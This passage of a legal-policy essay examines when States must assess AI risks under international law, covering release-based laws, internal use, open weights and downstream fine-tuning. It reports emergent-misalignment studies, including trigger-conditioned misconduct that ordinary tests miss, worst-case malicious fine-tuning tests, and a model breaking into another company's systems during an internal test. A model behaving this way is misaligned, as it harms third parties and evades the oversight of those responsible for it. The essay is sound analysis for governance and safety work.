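China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Article 2 exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The measures also regulate training data, but only for companies that offer a service to the public.

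Under a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. Most of the 31 risks the standard lists concern the content of answers, such as discrimination or material that Chinese law forbids. Such an assessment could show fairly well what a chatbot will tell Chinese users and still miss the danger that someone uses the model to attack a foreign hospital.

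A Chinese developer that served only customers abroad would fall outside the measures, although the no-harm rule exists to protect people abroad. The European trigger has the same gap, because a European company could sell a model everywhere except in the European Union.

#### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the treaty binds only States that ratify it. In principle, it covers the whole lifecycle of an AI system. Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. Where appropriate, States must require testing before a system becomes available for first use, and again after a significant modification.

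Article 3 excludes much of the earlier part of the lifecycle by exempting "research and development activities regarding artificial intelligence systems not yet made available for use". The exemption does not cover "testing or similar activities" that take place "in such a way that they have the potential to interfere with" human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Ordinary pretraining seems to fall within the exemption. A test that lets a model act on the live internet could fall within the exception, and an internal test in which a model breaks into another company's systems is a clear candidate. It is less certain whether reinforcement learning counts as an activity similar to testing. The exception depends on the potential for interference, so it can apply before any harm occurs.

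The exemption also leaves intact States' duty under Article 25 to exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research. A State could therefore have to tell other States about a danger found in a research project that the rest of the treaty does not cover.

#### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

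- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of them names a stage of development. That may change, because Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, is most worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. That would happen largely inside companies, so standards that applied only at release would miss much of it. Britain has no dedicated AI statute to trigger an assessment in the meantime, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government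 wants an international agreement before it introduces one.

### What this practice proves about custom

The many laws focused on release provide little evidence that States now accept release as the moment when the international duty to assess arises. Legislation can count as State practice, as the International Law Commission confirmed in its 2018 conclusions on identifying custom, but a custom also needs separate proof that States follow the practice as a matter of law.

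That proof is missing here. The EU Act sets conditions for selling on the EU's own market, and China's measures deal with what its own public sees. SB 53 counts deaths and damage wherever they occur, but its legislative findings cite transparency and public safety, not a duty to other countries. The scarcity of rules on training in these laws is even weaker evidence, because the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that States' failure to act creates custom only if they abstain because they feel legally bound to.

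Domestic politics is at least as good an explanation for the choice of release as the stage to assess. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, compared American state bills and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. Companies already published safety reports when they released models, so legislators met the least resistance when they regulated at that stage.

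American practice may not last in its present form either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that two members of Congress, one from each party, put forward in June 2026 to override state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed such a law, SB 53's release report could disappear, but the United States would still owe other countries the same care, just as Costa Rica's international duty remained despite an exemption in its domestic law.

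These laws are still relevant to what counts as reasonable care. They show that a developer can assess a frontier model before selling it, so a State that required nothing at release would struggle to argue that assessment was impractical. They set a plausible minimum at release, but they do not excuse a State from assessing risks that arise earlier.

### Use inside the company

The argument for treating release as the assessed project is hardest to defend for September and October, when Company A's staff use the model every day and no customer has access to it. If only external deployment counts, State A has nothing to assess during those two months.

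AI companies now use their models for substantial internal work, not just for short trials before a product launch. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is doubtful, but the increase is too large to dismiss. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. It also quotes a letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute, who warned that there is no reliable evidence that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe.

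A model in this role helps shape its successor. If it plants a flaw in the next model's code, the flaw may reach customers abroad who never use the first model. The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal test showed that a model can damage another company before anyone releases it.

#### The attack on lattice cryptography

In November 2026, public authorities responded to the work of another unreleased model. Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers, with results found by an internal Claude model. Three papers supported the security of some lattice systems. The fourth described a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly with problem size than exponential time does.

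The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two American standards that rely on lattices, but the panel expected the attack to improve. On 3 December, the American standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency said the papers were separate from other, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, according to the news site The Record.

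The model's work concerned foreign authorities without anyone outside the company having to use the model. But this is not an example of harm. The standards held, Anthropic chose to publish, and human mathematicians have long published attacks on encryption without any government first assessing the impact. The case for assessment would be stronger if the model had found an attack that ran on ordinary computers and broke the encryption that banks use today. People abroad would then have been at risk from the moment of discovery, because a thief or a careless employee could have spread the method. An assessment at release would have come too late, and would never have happened if the company didn't release the model.

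#### When internal use is contained

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000), a treaty on genetically engineered organisms, offers a useful comparison for internal and external deployment. Under the Protocol, the importing State must generally give its informed agreement before the first shipment of a living modified organism for release into its environment. Organisms destined for "contained use" are exempt from that procedure. The treaty defines contained use by measures that "effectively limit their contact with, and their impact on, the external environment", so keeping organisms in a laboratory is not enough if they can get out.

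By analogy, a model that runs on isolated computers with well-guarded weights would be contained. A model that has internet access and company passwords and writes code for its successor would not be, even if everyone who gives it instructions works for the same company. The analogy is not legally binding, but it fits the International Court of Justice's general test, which is whether an activity risks significant harm across a border, regardless of whether it has customers.

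State A should therefore treat uncontained internal use as part of what it must assess. If the April assessment covered how staff would use the model and what it could reach, State A may need no further assessment in September. If it covered only training and sale, State A needs another assessment before staff give the model real work.

#### Which laws reach it

SB 53 applies to internal use more directly than its definition of "deploy" suggests. A large developer must publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how it reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of this risk.

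The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, requires developers to send similar summaries to an office in the state's financial services department. The main difference is that the New York office must agree to any schedule other than the quarterly one. Neither state requires developers to wait for a reply before using a model internally. If Company A were subject to SB 53 and sent a summary on 31 August, the next could come on 30 November, after customers had received the model. Other countries would have no right to see either summary.

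European law is less clear. The Commission counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The preamble exempts other, purely internal use (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*), but its next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. However, a preamble cannot create a duty by itself, although it can help to interpret a law.

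Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argues that the Act's exclusion for research ends when any deployment begins, internal or external. It acknowledges an opposing argument for general-purpose models, because the Act mentions "placing on the market" for these but not putting them into service. This uncertainty matters most for a model that a company never releases. If Company A plans a European sale in November, the duty to assess the model throughout its life already applies in September.

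The Council of Europe's research exemption raises a similar problem because it covers systems "not yet made available for use" without specifying to whom. A government could reasonably argue that a model is available for use once hundreds of employees rely on it.

If all these laws applied to Company A, they would require the following:

| Law | For internal use from September | For the sale in November |
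|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Continuing assessment, because the company plans a European sale | Full assessment before the sale; report to the AI Office, with a possible delay of 15 business days |
| SB 53 | Published policy; regular confidential summaries of any assessment | Public report by the time of sale |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
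| China's interim measures | Nothing | Security assessment and filing, if the service can influence public opinion |
| Council of Europe convention | Unclear | State measures to assess risk, with testing where appropriate |

Anthropic has gone further than these laws in one respect. When Amodei announced the pretraining delay, the company also undertook, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (research into making AI more capable). This treats the start of internal use as a separate decision. Two weeks may be enough to run tests and act on the results, but it would hardly be enough to consult other governments, for which the International Law Commission's articles allow up to six months. Because the wait is a company's voluntary rule, it is also not evidence of what States accept as law.

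### Releases that a developer can and cannot undo

"Release" covers several decisions that differ in how much control the developer keeps. With limited access, a company gives the model to a small group of vetted customers. With general access, anyone can sign up. The company can withdraw the model in both cases, but not if it has published the weights. In all three cases, it cannot take back a pathogen recipe or malicious software that someone has already obtained from the model.

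A hypothetical example shows how the risk grows. Suppose one user in a million wants help attacking a hospital's network, and the company's safeguards stop 98 percent of them. If the company publishes the weights, assume that the same number of would-be attackers can run the model and that all of them remove the safeguards.

| Kind of release | People with access | Expected attackers | Attackers who get help | What the company can still undo |
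|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | All further use |
| General access | 100 million | 100 | 2 | All further use |
| Published weights | 100 million | 100 | 100 | Nothing |

Moving from limited to general access multiplies the number of attackers. Publication adds no attackers in this example, but it removes the safeguards that stopped 98 of them. An assessment of one kind of release is therefore of little use for judging the next. Anthropic treated general access as a separate decision in November 2026, when it paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

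The laws on release do not reflect these differences well. The EU's definition refers to the *first* making available of a model, so a small paid trial in Europe could meet it. The Commission also lists a first upload for public download as an example, but does not say whether this counts when the company already sells access to the same model. The Code of Practice partly addresses the problem by requiring a new report when changes in a model's use materially undermine the earlier justification.

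SB 53 has a similar weakness. It requires a release report for a new model or a substantially modified one. If a company sells access to a model for six months and then publishes the same weights, it is debatable whether the model still counts as new. The law could therefore require a report when the company starts selling access but no further report when it publishes the weights, even though only publication is irreversible.

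#### The last decision that the State of origin controls

Before Company A publishes the weights, State A can forbid publication, delay it, demand changes or warn other governments. Afterwards, State A can fine the company or order it to delete its own copy, but neither step affects copies abroad. Most people who run those copies are under other States' jurisdiction, and many will be impossible to identify.

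This matters legally because due diligence depends on what a State is able to do. In its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice measured the duty to prevent genocide partly by a State's "capacity to influence effectively" the people likely to commit it. That was a different duty, but the same reasoning applies to any standard of reasonable effort. State A's capacity to influence how people use the model falls sharply on the day of publication, so before then it must take whatever measures are required to address that use, including changes that others may foreseeably make to the model.

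Theft can end State A's control sooner. If someone steals the weights in May, State A never gets to make a meaningful decision about their publication.

People who favour open models object that assessors often exaggerate the danger. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that publication adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The objection is a good one, because if an equally capable model has been freely available for a year, one more may make little difference. Publication also lets outside researchers study a model and helps countries that cannot afford to train their own.

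But to find out, someone has to compare the new model with what already exists, and that comparison is part of an assessment. The choice of comparison also matters. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. A Californian developer therefore cannot use that exclusion merely by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives the same dangerous answers. Without this limit, each developer could cite the previous developer's release as a reason to ignore the risks of its own model.

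Publishing the weights brings a separate source of harm, as the port beside the Botnia mill did. This is true even though Company A might say that publication was always an integral part of the project because it announced in January that it would eventually publish them. The November assessment assumed that the company could block abusive customers and withdraw the model. Before Company A uploads the weights, State A needs an assessment that assumes the company can do neither.

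## Fine-tuning by others: whose project and which State's duty

After Company A publishes its model's weights, Company B downloads them in State B and trains the model for about a week on 40 rented chips. The run costs about $14,000 at $2 per chip-hour. State A has no authority over Company B, and State B may know almost nothing about the model. If the altered model could do serious harm in other countries, at least one of the two governments should have assessed the risk beforehand.

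In its San Juan judgment, the International Court of Justice placed the duty to assess on "the State pursuing the activity". This meant that Costa Rica, which was building the road, had to assess it, rather than Nicaragua, which might be harmed. The Court therefore had no reason to consider two States that each contribute to the same risk. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles define the State of origin as the State where the activity is planned or carried out, or which has jurisdiction or control over it. Publishing a model and fine-tuning it could be separate activities, each with its own State of origin, or the fine-tuning could be merely an effect of the publication.

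### Fine-tuning as State B's own project

Company B chooses the data, the purpose and the customers. State B is the government that can inspect the company's plans and order it to stop. Since due diligence depends on what a State can do, there is a good case that the duty falls on State B. It cannot reply that the original model was harmless, because Article 6 of the Commission's articles also requires prior authorization for any plan that may turn a harmless activity into a risky one.

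This case assumes that Company B has its own copy of the weights. Some developers instead let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The training then runs on machines that Company A controls, so State A can regulate it through Company A. The European Commission similarly suggests that, under the EU's AI Act, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. If Company B instead downloads the weights and rents its 40 chips in a third country, that country also has jurisdiction over the training.

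State B's main difficulty is a lack of information. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out that a downstream developer may know only part of how the original model was made, so it can weaken a safeguard without noticing. State B usually knows even less than Company B. It may also lack specialists who can test a frontier model.

The number of altered models makes this worse. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, held more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of which seemed to be altered versions of others. Assessing them all, at one working day each, would occupy more than 4,000 officials for a year.

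These difficulties limit what State B can reasonably do but do not remove its duty. According to the United Nations commentary on the articles, a State's economic level affects how much care others can expect of it but cannot excuse it from the duty altogether. The original model also already exists, so anyone with enough chips can test it before and after the fine-tuning, an advantage Uruguay lacked when it judged plans for an unbuilt mill.

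State A could supply some of the missing information. Company A's model may put State B's own people at risk, which would make State B a State likely to be affected. Article 8 would then require State A to send it the assessment and the technical information behind it. But Article 14 lets State A withhold industrial secrets and data vital to its national security, and a developer would probably classify much of what State B needs as one or the other.

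State B can therefore hardly be at fault for failing to examine every small fine-tuning run. It is more likely to be at fault if it does not require companies to notify it when their fine-tuning could make a model dangerous.

### Fine-tuning as an effect of State A's release

Company A publishes the weights so that others can use and alter the model. When State A considers the publication, it can be almost certain that someone will fine-tune the model, even though it does not know that Company B exists. Because State A is the last government that can prevent this, it would have to include later alterations in its assessment of the release.

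The United Nations commentary contains a serious objection to this argument. It requires the harm to arise from the very nature of the activity. In its example of a weapons stockpile, storage carries a risk of explosion but does not entail that anyone will use the weapons in war. By the same reasoning, a State that allows a model's publication might have to consider the model's defects but not what a foreign company chooses to do with it.

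The comparison is imperfect because a stockpile stays in its owner's hands, whereas publication gives the model to everyone. An arms export is a closer comparison. Under Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty, adopted in 2013, a State must assess before authorizing an export whether the buyer could use the weapons to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. If the risk is overriding, the State must refuse. The treaty shows that a government can assess what foreigners may do with something it lets out of the country. But it binds only its parties, and States' use of a treaty to create this duty suggests that they did not think general law already contained it.

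State A can also object that it has no control over Company B, but it could have acted before publication. Whether it could have foreseen the effects of fine-tuning is a harder question. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, knew of no technique that would let a developer calculate in advance the most that a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon.

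If that is right, State A cannot be expected to predict how Company B's data will change the model. It can still assess how dangerous the model would become if a skilled and determined group tried to make it dangerous. That assessment concerns the release itself and does not require knowing who downloads the weights.

### Duties for both States

State A and State B make separate decisions at different times, so each can owe an assessment of its own decision. In the Bosnia case, the International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the duty to prevent genocide. It said that a State that fails to use the means it has cannot defend itself by showing that its efforts alone would not have been enough, because the combined efforts of several States might have succeeded.

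When two States share a duty, each may leave the work to the other. State A can argue that the harm depended on Company B's choice of data, and State B can argue that the model was already dangerous when it arrived. Both arguments can be partly true, but if both governments rely on them, nobody assesses the risk of combining this model with this data.

This objection applies more to a vague division of the work than to the idea that both States have duties. If State B had the whole duty, nobody would have to examine the release, which no later decision can reverse. If State A had the whole duty, it would have to predict the plans of companies it has never heard of. Separate duties are the soundest of the three readings, provided each State knows what it has to examine. No court has divided the duty this way for AI, but EU law has tried to draw a similar line between companies.

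### The European Union's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a downstream developer becomes the provider of a modified model only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

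Sometimes the downstream developer cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a fixed one:

- 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, which is a third of the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for presuming such risk;
- 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models, which is a third of the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model.

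The new provider's ordinary duties cover only the modification, as Orrick explains. It documents what it changed, and its copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. The guidelines are stricter if the original model poses systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the altered model has equally advanced capabilities, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

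Company A used 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, so the compute threshold for anyone who alters its finished model is 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table also includes an imaginary Company C, which buys the model after pretraining, when Company A has used only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Who trains the model further | Computation used | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company B, on the finished model | 10²² FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Not a provider: its run is about 0.002% of the original |
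| Company B, if it cannot learn or estimate Company A's total | 10²² FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not a provider: its run is about 0.3% of the line |
| Company C, on the pretrained model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | Provider of a modified model |
| Company A itself | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Still the provider of the same model |

Company B could make its run 14,000 times larger before reaching the threshold. If it did not know Company A's total, it would reach the substitute threshold at about 330 times the run's current size. A downstream developer can face a much stricter limit because the original developer kept its total secret.

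#### The same training by a different company

Company C and Company A would do the same reinforcement learning and could end up with identical weights. Company C would become a provider because it used 40 percent of the original computation. Company A could use ten times as much without crossing a threshold, because the Commission treats everything the original developer does to its model as part of one lifecycle.

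The asymmetry makes some sense because Company A is already a provider and must keep assessing the model's risk throughout its life, while Company C had no duties of this kind until its modification crossed the threshold. Company C may also know little about how Company A made the model. The rule makes a new company responsible when the original provider can no longer answer for the result. The Commission explains that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk.

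The asymmetry would be harder to defend as a rule for States. If Company C were in State C, its training would need an assessment because of the harm it might cause, whatever share of the total computation it used, and so would the same training done by Company A in its own State. Under the no-harm rule, which company does the training may determine which State has to assess it, but does not affect how dangerous the training is.

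The threshold is also imprecise, because the guidelines accept an estimate that the company believes to be accurate within 30 percent. If Company C's true figure were 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it could honestly report 0.93 × 10²⁶ and fall below the threshold. Several companies could also alter a model in turn without any of them becoming a provider. If three companies each added 30 percent to the total for the model they received, the computation would more than double, but each company would stay below the threshold if it measured its run against the model it started from. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal study, lists fine-tuning along the value chain among the issues that may create loopholes in the Act.

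#### Who assesses a small modification

If the Commission thinks that a developer cannot foresee the effects of modifications above the one-third threshold, it seems to assume that a developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Company B's run is below the threshold, so under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, Company A's assessment of systemic risk would be the only one, however Company B altered the model. Other parts of the Act could still apply to a product that Company B built with it.

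A study by Pacchiardi and colleagues, published by the Commission's own research centre, casts doubt on that assumption. If nobody can put an upper limit on the effect of a given amount of fine-tuning, a small modification may also surprise the original developer.

The rule also affects enforcement. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties. Company B would not be such a provider merely because it had fine-tuned Company A's model.

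### Whether computation tracks the risk

A high computation threshold exempts the thousands of developers who adapt models for translation or customer service. The European Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for capabilities and expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), published by CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, warns that computation may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as fine-tuning, distillation and small specialised models improve.

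Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others, which estimated how much extra training computation would match the improvement from various techniques that use less computation. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and many matched more than a twentyfold one, although fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. For Company A's model, 1 percent is 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one thirty-third of the EU's threshold. Some of the techniques, such as giving a model a web browser or a program that organises its work, may need no further training, in which case a test based on training computation would miss them.

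These gains were measured on benchmarks using models now several generations old, so the multiples may not hold for current models. The benchmarks also measure general ability, while two later lines of research bear more directly on danger.

#### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

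In the control experiments, neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, produced the effect. The apparent intention behind the examples seems to have mattered more than the code itself. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only if a trigger appeared, its broader misconduct also appeared only with the trigger, so an ordinary test could miss it.

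The team published an expanded version in *Nature* in January 2026, reporting that the rate rose from about 20 percent in GPT-4o to about 50 percent in the newer GPT-4.1. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had already produced the effect with other kinds of harmful advice, including bad medical advice, in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

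This kind of fine-tuning takes little computation. Betley's team also found a weaker form of the effect in an open model with 32 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so if the 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens, fine-tuning that model took roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or less than half an hour on one of Company A's chips. Company B's run uses about 17,000 times as much computation.

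A disturbing answer in a chat falls far short of significant harm in another country, and the experiments do not show that these models became more capable of causing such harm. The change may also be easy to correct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. The change matters here mainly because a well-meaning Company B could cause it by accident. Company A could not have predicted it from the size of the run, but Company B could discover much of it by testing the altered model on subjects outside its own field.

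#### Looking for the worst case before publication

OpenAI examined deliberate misuse before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues acted as a skilled, well-funded attacker and fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as they could make it in biological threats and cyberattacks. They then compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which OpenAI offered only through its own services, and with open models already available to download.

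The altered model performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "high" danger in both fields. It might have slightly increased what people could already do in biology with existing open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results were part of OpenAI's reason for publishing the weights.

This is close to the assessment that State A would need. The researchers did not have to know who would download the model, and they finished while the company could still decide against publication. But the company was judging its own product, and the study covered only two fields. A later attacker with better training methods might get more capability out of the same weights. The study also compared the model with the open models of summer 2025, so a developer cannot reuse that comparison for a stronger model today.

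The case also shows that a relative threshold is poorly suited to deliberate misuse. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took about 2.1 million chip-hours. An attacker with $1 million could rent 500,000 chip-hours at $2 each, about 24 percent of the training total. If the chips were equally fast, even this effort would stay below the one-third threshold. At the chip speed assumed for Company A, the original training would have used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

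Computation can therefore help a State to find large modifications, but a small run is weak evidence that the risk is small.

### Proposals for regulating downstream developers

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, with the European Union and Britain mainly in mind:

- Duties on downstream developers would let a regulator act directly against a dangerous modification, but they would burden many small companies, some of which could not assess the risk properly.
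- Duties on the original developer would keep the number of regulated companies small. The developer could check who its customers are, watch what they do and leave a margin of safety for likely modifications.
- Voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law would require the least new regulation, but guidance may be ignored and liability law acts only after the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance immediately and including later modifications in any duties that governments place on original developers. They advise governments to watch for harm from modified models and to place duties directly on downstream developers only if the other measures prove inadequate. They acknowledge that verifiable examples of such harm were surprisingly scarce in early 2025, perhaps because harm is difficult to trace to a modification.

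If direct duties became necessary, they would apply only to developers who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had another reason to believe that the modification might create an unacceptable risk. They would then register with an authority and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had taken effective measures against it. A large amount of computation could be one of several warning signs. Williams and colleagues suggest that the computation threshold for modifications might at first be as high as 10 percent of the threshold for regulating original developers.

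This test fits the no-harm rule better than the EU's one-third rule does, because it is based on risk. But it applies only to models that the law already covers, while the duty to prevent cross-border harm has no such limit. If a regime covered only models above 10²⁵ FLOP, someone could make gpt-oss-120b more dangerous without coming under it. Williams and colleagues accept that a less advanced model could in theory become dangerous after modification, but they do not want to extend regulation to otherwise unregulated models.

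People who favour open models object more strongly to duties on the original developer. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (*Science*, 2024), Bommasani and colleagues warned that making developers liable for harm that others cause downstream would burden open developers most, because they cannot control how people use their models. This could discourage them from publishing models at all. Williams and colleagues largely concede this, calling many of their own proposed duties impractical for open models.

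The objection has less force against a duty to assess than against liability. Liability makes Company A pay for Company B's conduct, whereas an assessment requires someone to study a foreseeable danger once, before publication. The assessment costs money and may delay the release, but the developer doesn't have to control anyone afterwards.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computation threshold with a structured search for risks that the modification introduces or increases. They would have the original developer test the base model under general conditions, and the company that adapts it test the new version in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can repeat a harmful request on both versions and see which company's work caused the problem. Hacker and Holweg are concerned with compliance and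 liability in the EU, but this division of testing would work just as well between two governments.

### What each State has to assess

A person who wants to build a weapon will not submit a plan to State B, so State A has to assume that some users will alter the model with bad intentions and that no government will review their work. State B is better placed to deal with lawful companies, because State A cannot know their particular plans.

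| Matter | State A, before publication | State B, before the fine-tuning and use of the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | The most that a capable attacker could plausibly get out of the model | What this company's data and methods may add |
| Safeguards | What happens if users remove them | Whether this project weakens them, and what could replace them |
| Unintended changes | The general possibility, with a warning to users | Tests of this altered model against the original |
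| Setting | The main kinds of use to expect | The actual users, and the systems the model can reach |
| Possible response | Refuse, delay or change the release | Stop the project or restrict its use |

State B's assessment can be brief if State A has carried out its own and shared the results. The EU has a comparable principle for high-risk AI systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it and covered it in the first assessment. By analogy, State B could rely on State A's assessment for any change that it covered.

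Suppose the published model completes an attack on a company's network in 30 percent of test attempts. Before publication, experts working for State A fine-tune it as an attacker might and raise the figure to 45 percent. State A decides that the world can tolerate an open model that succeeds 45 percent of the time, and allows publication. Company B then plans to train the model on reports of security flaws to help hospitals find weaknesses in their systems.

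If a small trial suggests that the finished version will reach 40 percent, State B can rely on State A's figure for the ability itself, but it must still consider which hospital systems the model can enter and whether the training has changed its behaviour elsewhere. If the trial suggests 60 percent, State B needs a full assessment before Company B continues, because nobody has assessed that level of risk. This is so even though the run would use only about 0.002 percent of the original computation.

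If State A allowed publication without asking what an attacker could do with the weights, it failed its own duty on the day of release, even if Company B's project turns out to be harmless. State B's position depends on what it knew or should have known. It could hardly be blamed for missing one $14,000 run by a company that hid its work, but its defence would be much weaker if Company B had advertised its hacking model for months and no law in State B allowed anyone to ask for an assessment.

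## Assessing in stages, and what may be left for later

State A could make only a short assessment of the training run in April, let Company A begin, and study the model's abilities and release once there is a model to test. In a staged assessment like this, an early decision gets a broad study and later decisions get more detailed ones. This suits AI because testers cannot measure what an untrained model will do. It also gives governments an easy excuse to put off the fuller study, which may never happen, or may come when nobody is willing to act on it.

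The International Court of Justice has not ruled on how much of an assessment a State may postpone. It accepts a preliminary assessment followed by a full one, but expects both to be finished before the work begins. The closest rulings on postponement come from human rights law, EU law and the domestic law of Britain and the United States. They might persuade a court applying the no-harm rule, but they would not bind it.

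### Norway's three decisions on oil

The fullest discussion is in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), which became final in January 2026. Norwegian law divides an offshore oil project into three decisions:

1. Opening an area. The energy ministry assesses the likely environmental, economic and social effects and consults the public, and parliament then decides.
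2. Awarding a production licence. Despite its name, this licence lets a company explore but not start production. The law requires no impact assessment at this point.
3. Approving a production plan. A company that finds a profitable deposit must submit a plan for developing it, normally with an impact assessment, and the ministry may refuse.

Norway's parliament opened the south-east Barents Sea in 2013, and in June 2016 the ministry awarded ten licences there and in the neighbouring south Barents Sea. The assessment for the 2013 opening drew on 24 studies and forecast emissions of up to 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It did not assess the effects of burning the exported oil and gas abroad, although this accounts for about 95 percent of the emissions from Norwegian petroleum. At that ratio, 600,000 tonnes a year from production would mean about 11.4 million tonnes a year elsewhere.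 The ministry told parliament that climate effects could be followed up later, in its work on management plans.

Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth Norway challenged the licences. Norway's Supreme Court rejected their case in December 2020 by eleven votes to four. The majority reasoned that nobody knew whether the area held any oil, that production could not start before 2030, and that exploration itself would hardly affect the climate. It therefore concluded that the best time to assess the effects of burning the oil was when a company submitted a production plan.

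Justice Webster, writing for the four dissenters, thought that the ministry should have made a general analysis in 2013, and that one using a few production scenarios would have been enough. In Webster's view, an assessment must come before the decision it concerns, not just before the harm.

The companies found nothing worth extracting and returned all ten licences.

### Why the European Court accepted the delay

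The two groups then relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Since 2024 the European Court of Human Rights has read it as including a right to effective protection from the serious effects of climate change. Norway argued that exploration licences were too remote from any such effects. The judges disagreed, because nobody in Norway can extract oil without exploring first, and the need for further permits does not break that link. It also made no difference that the licences had been returned, because people have a right to know about a risk so that they can avert it, whether or not the harm later occurs.

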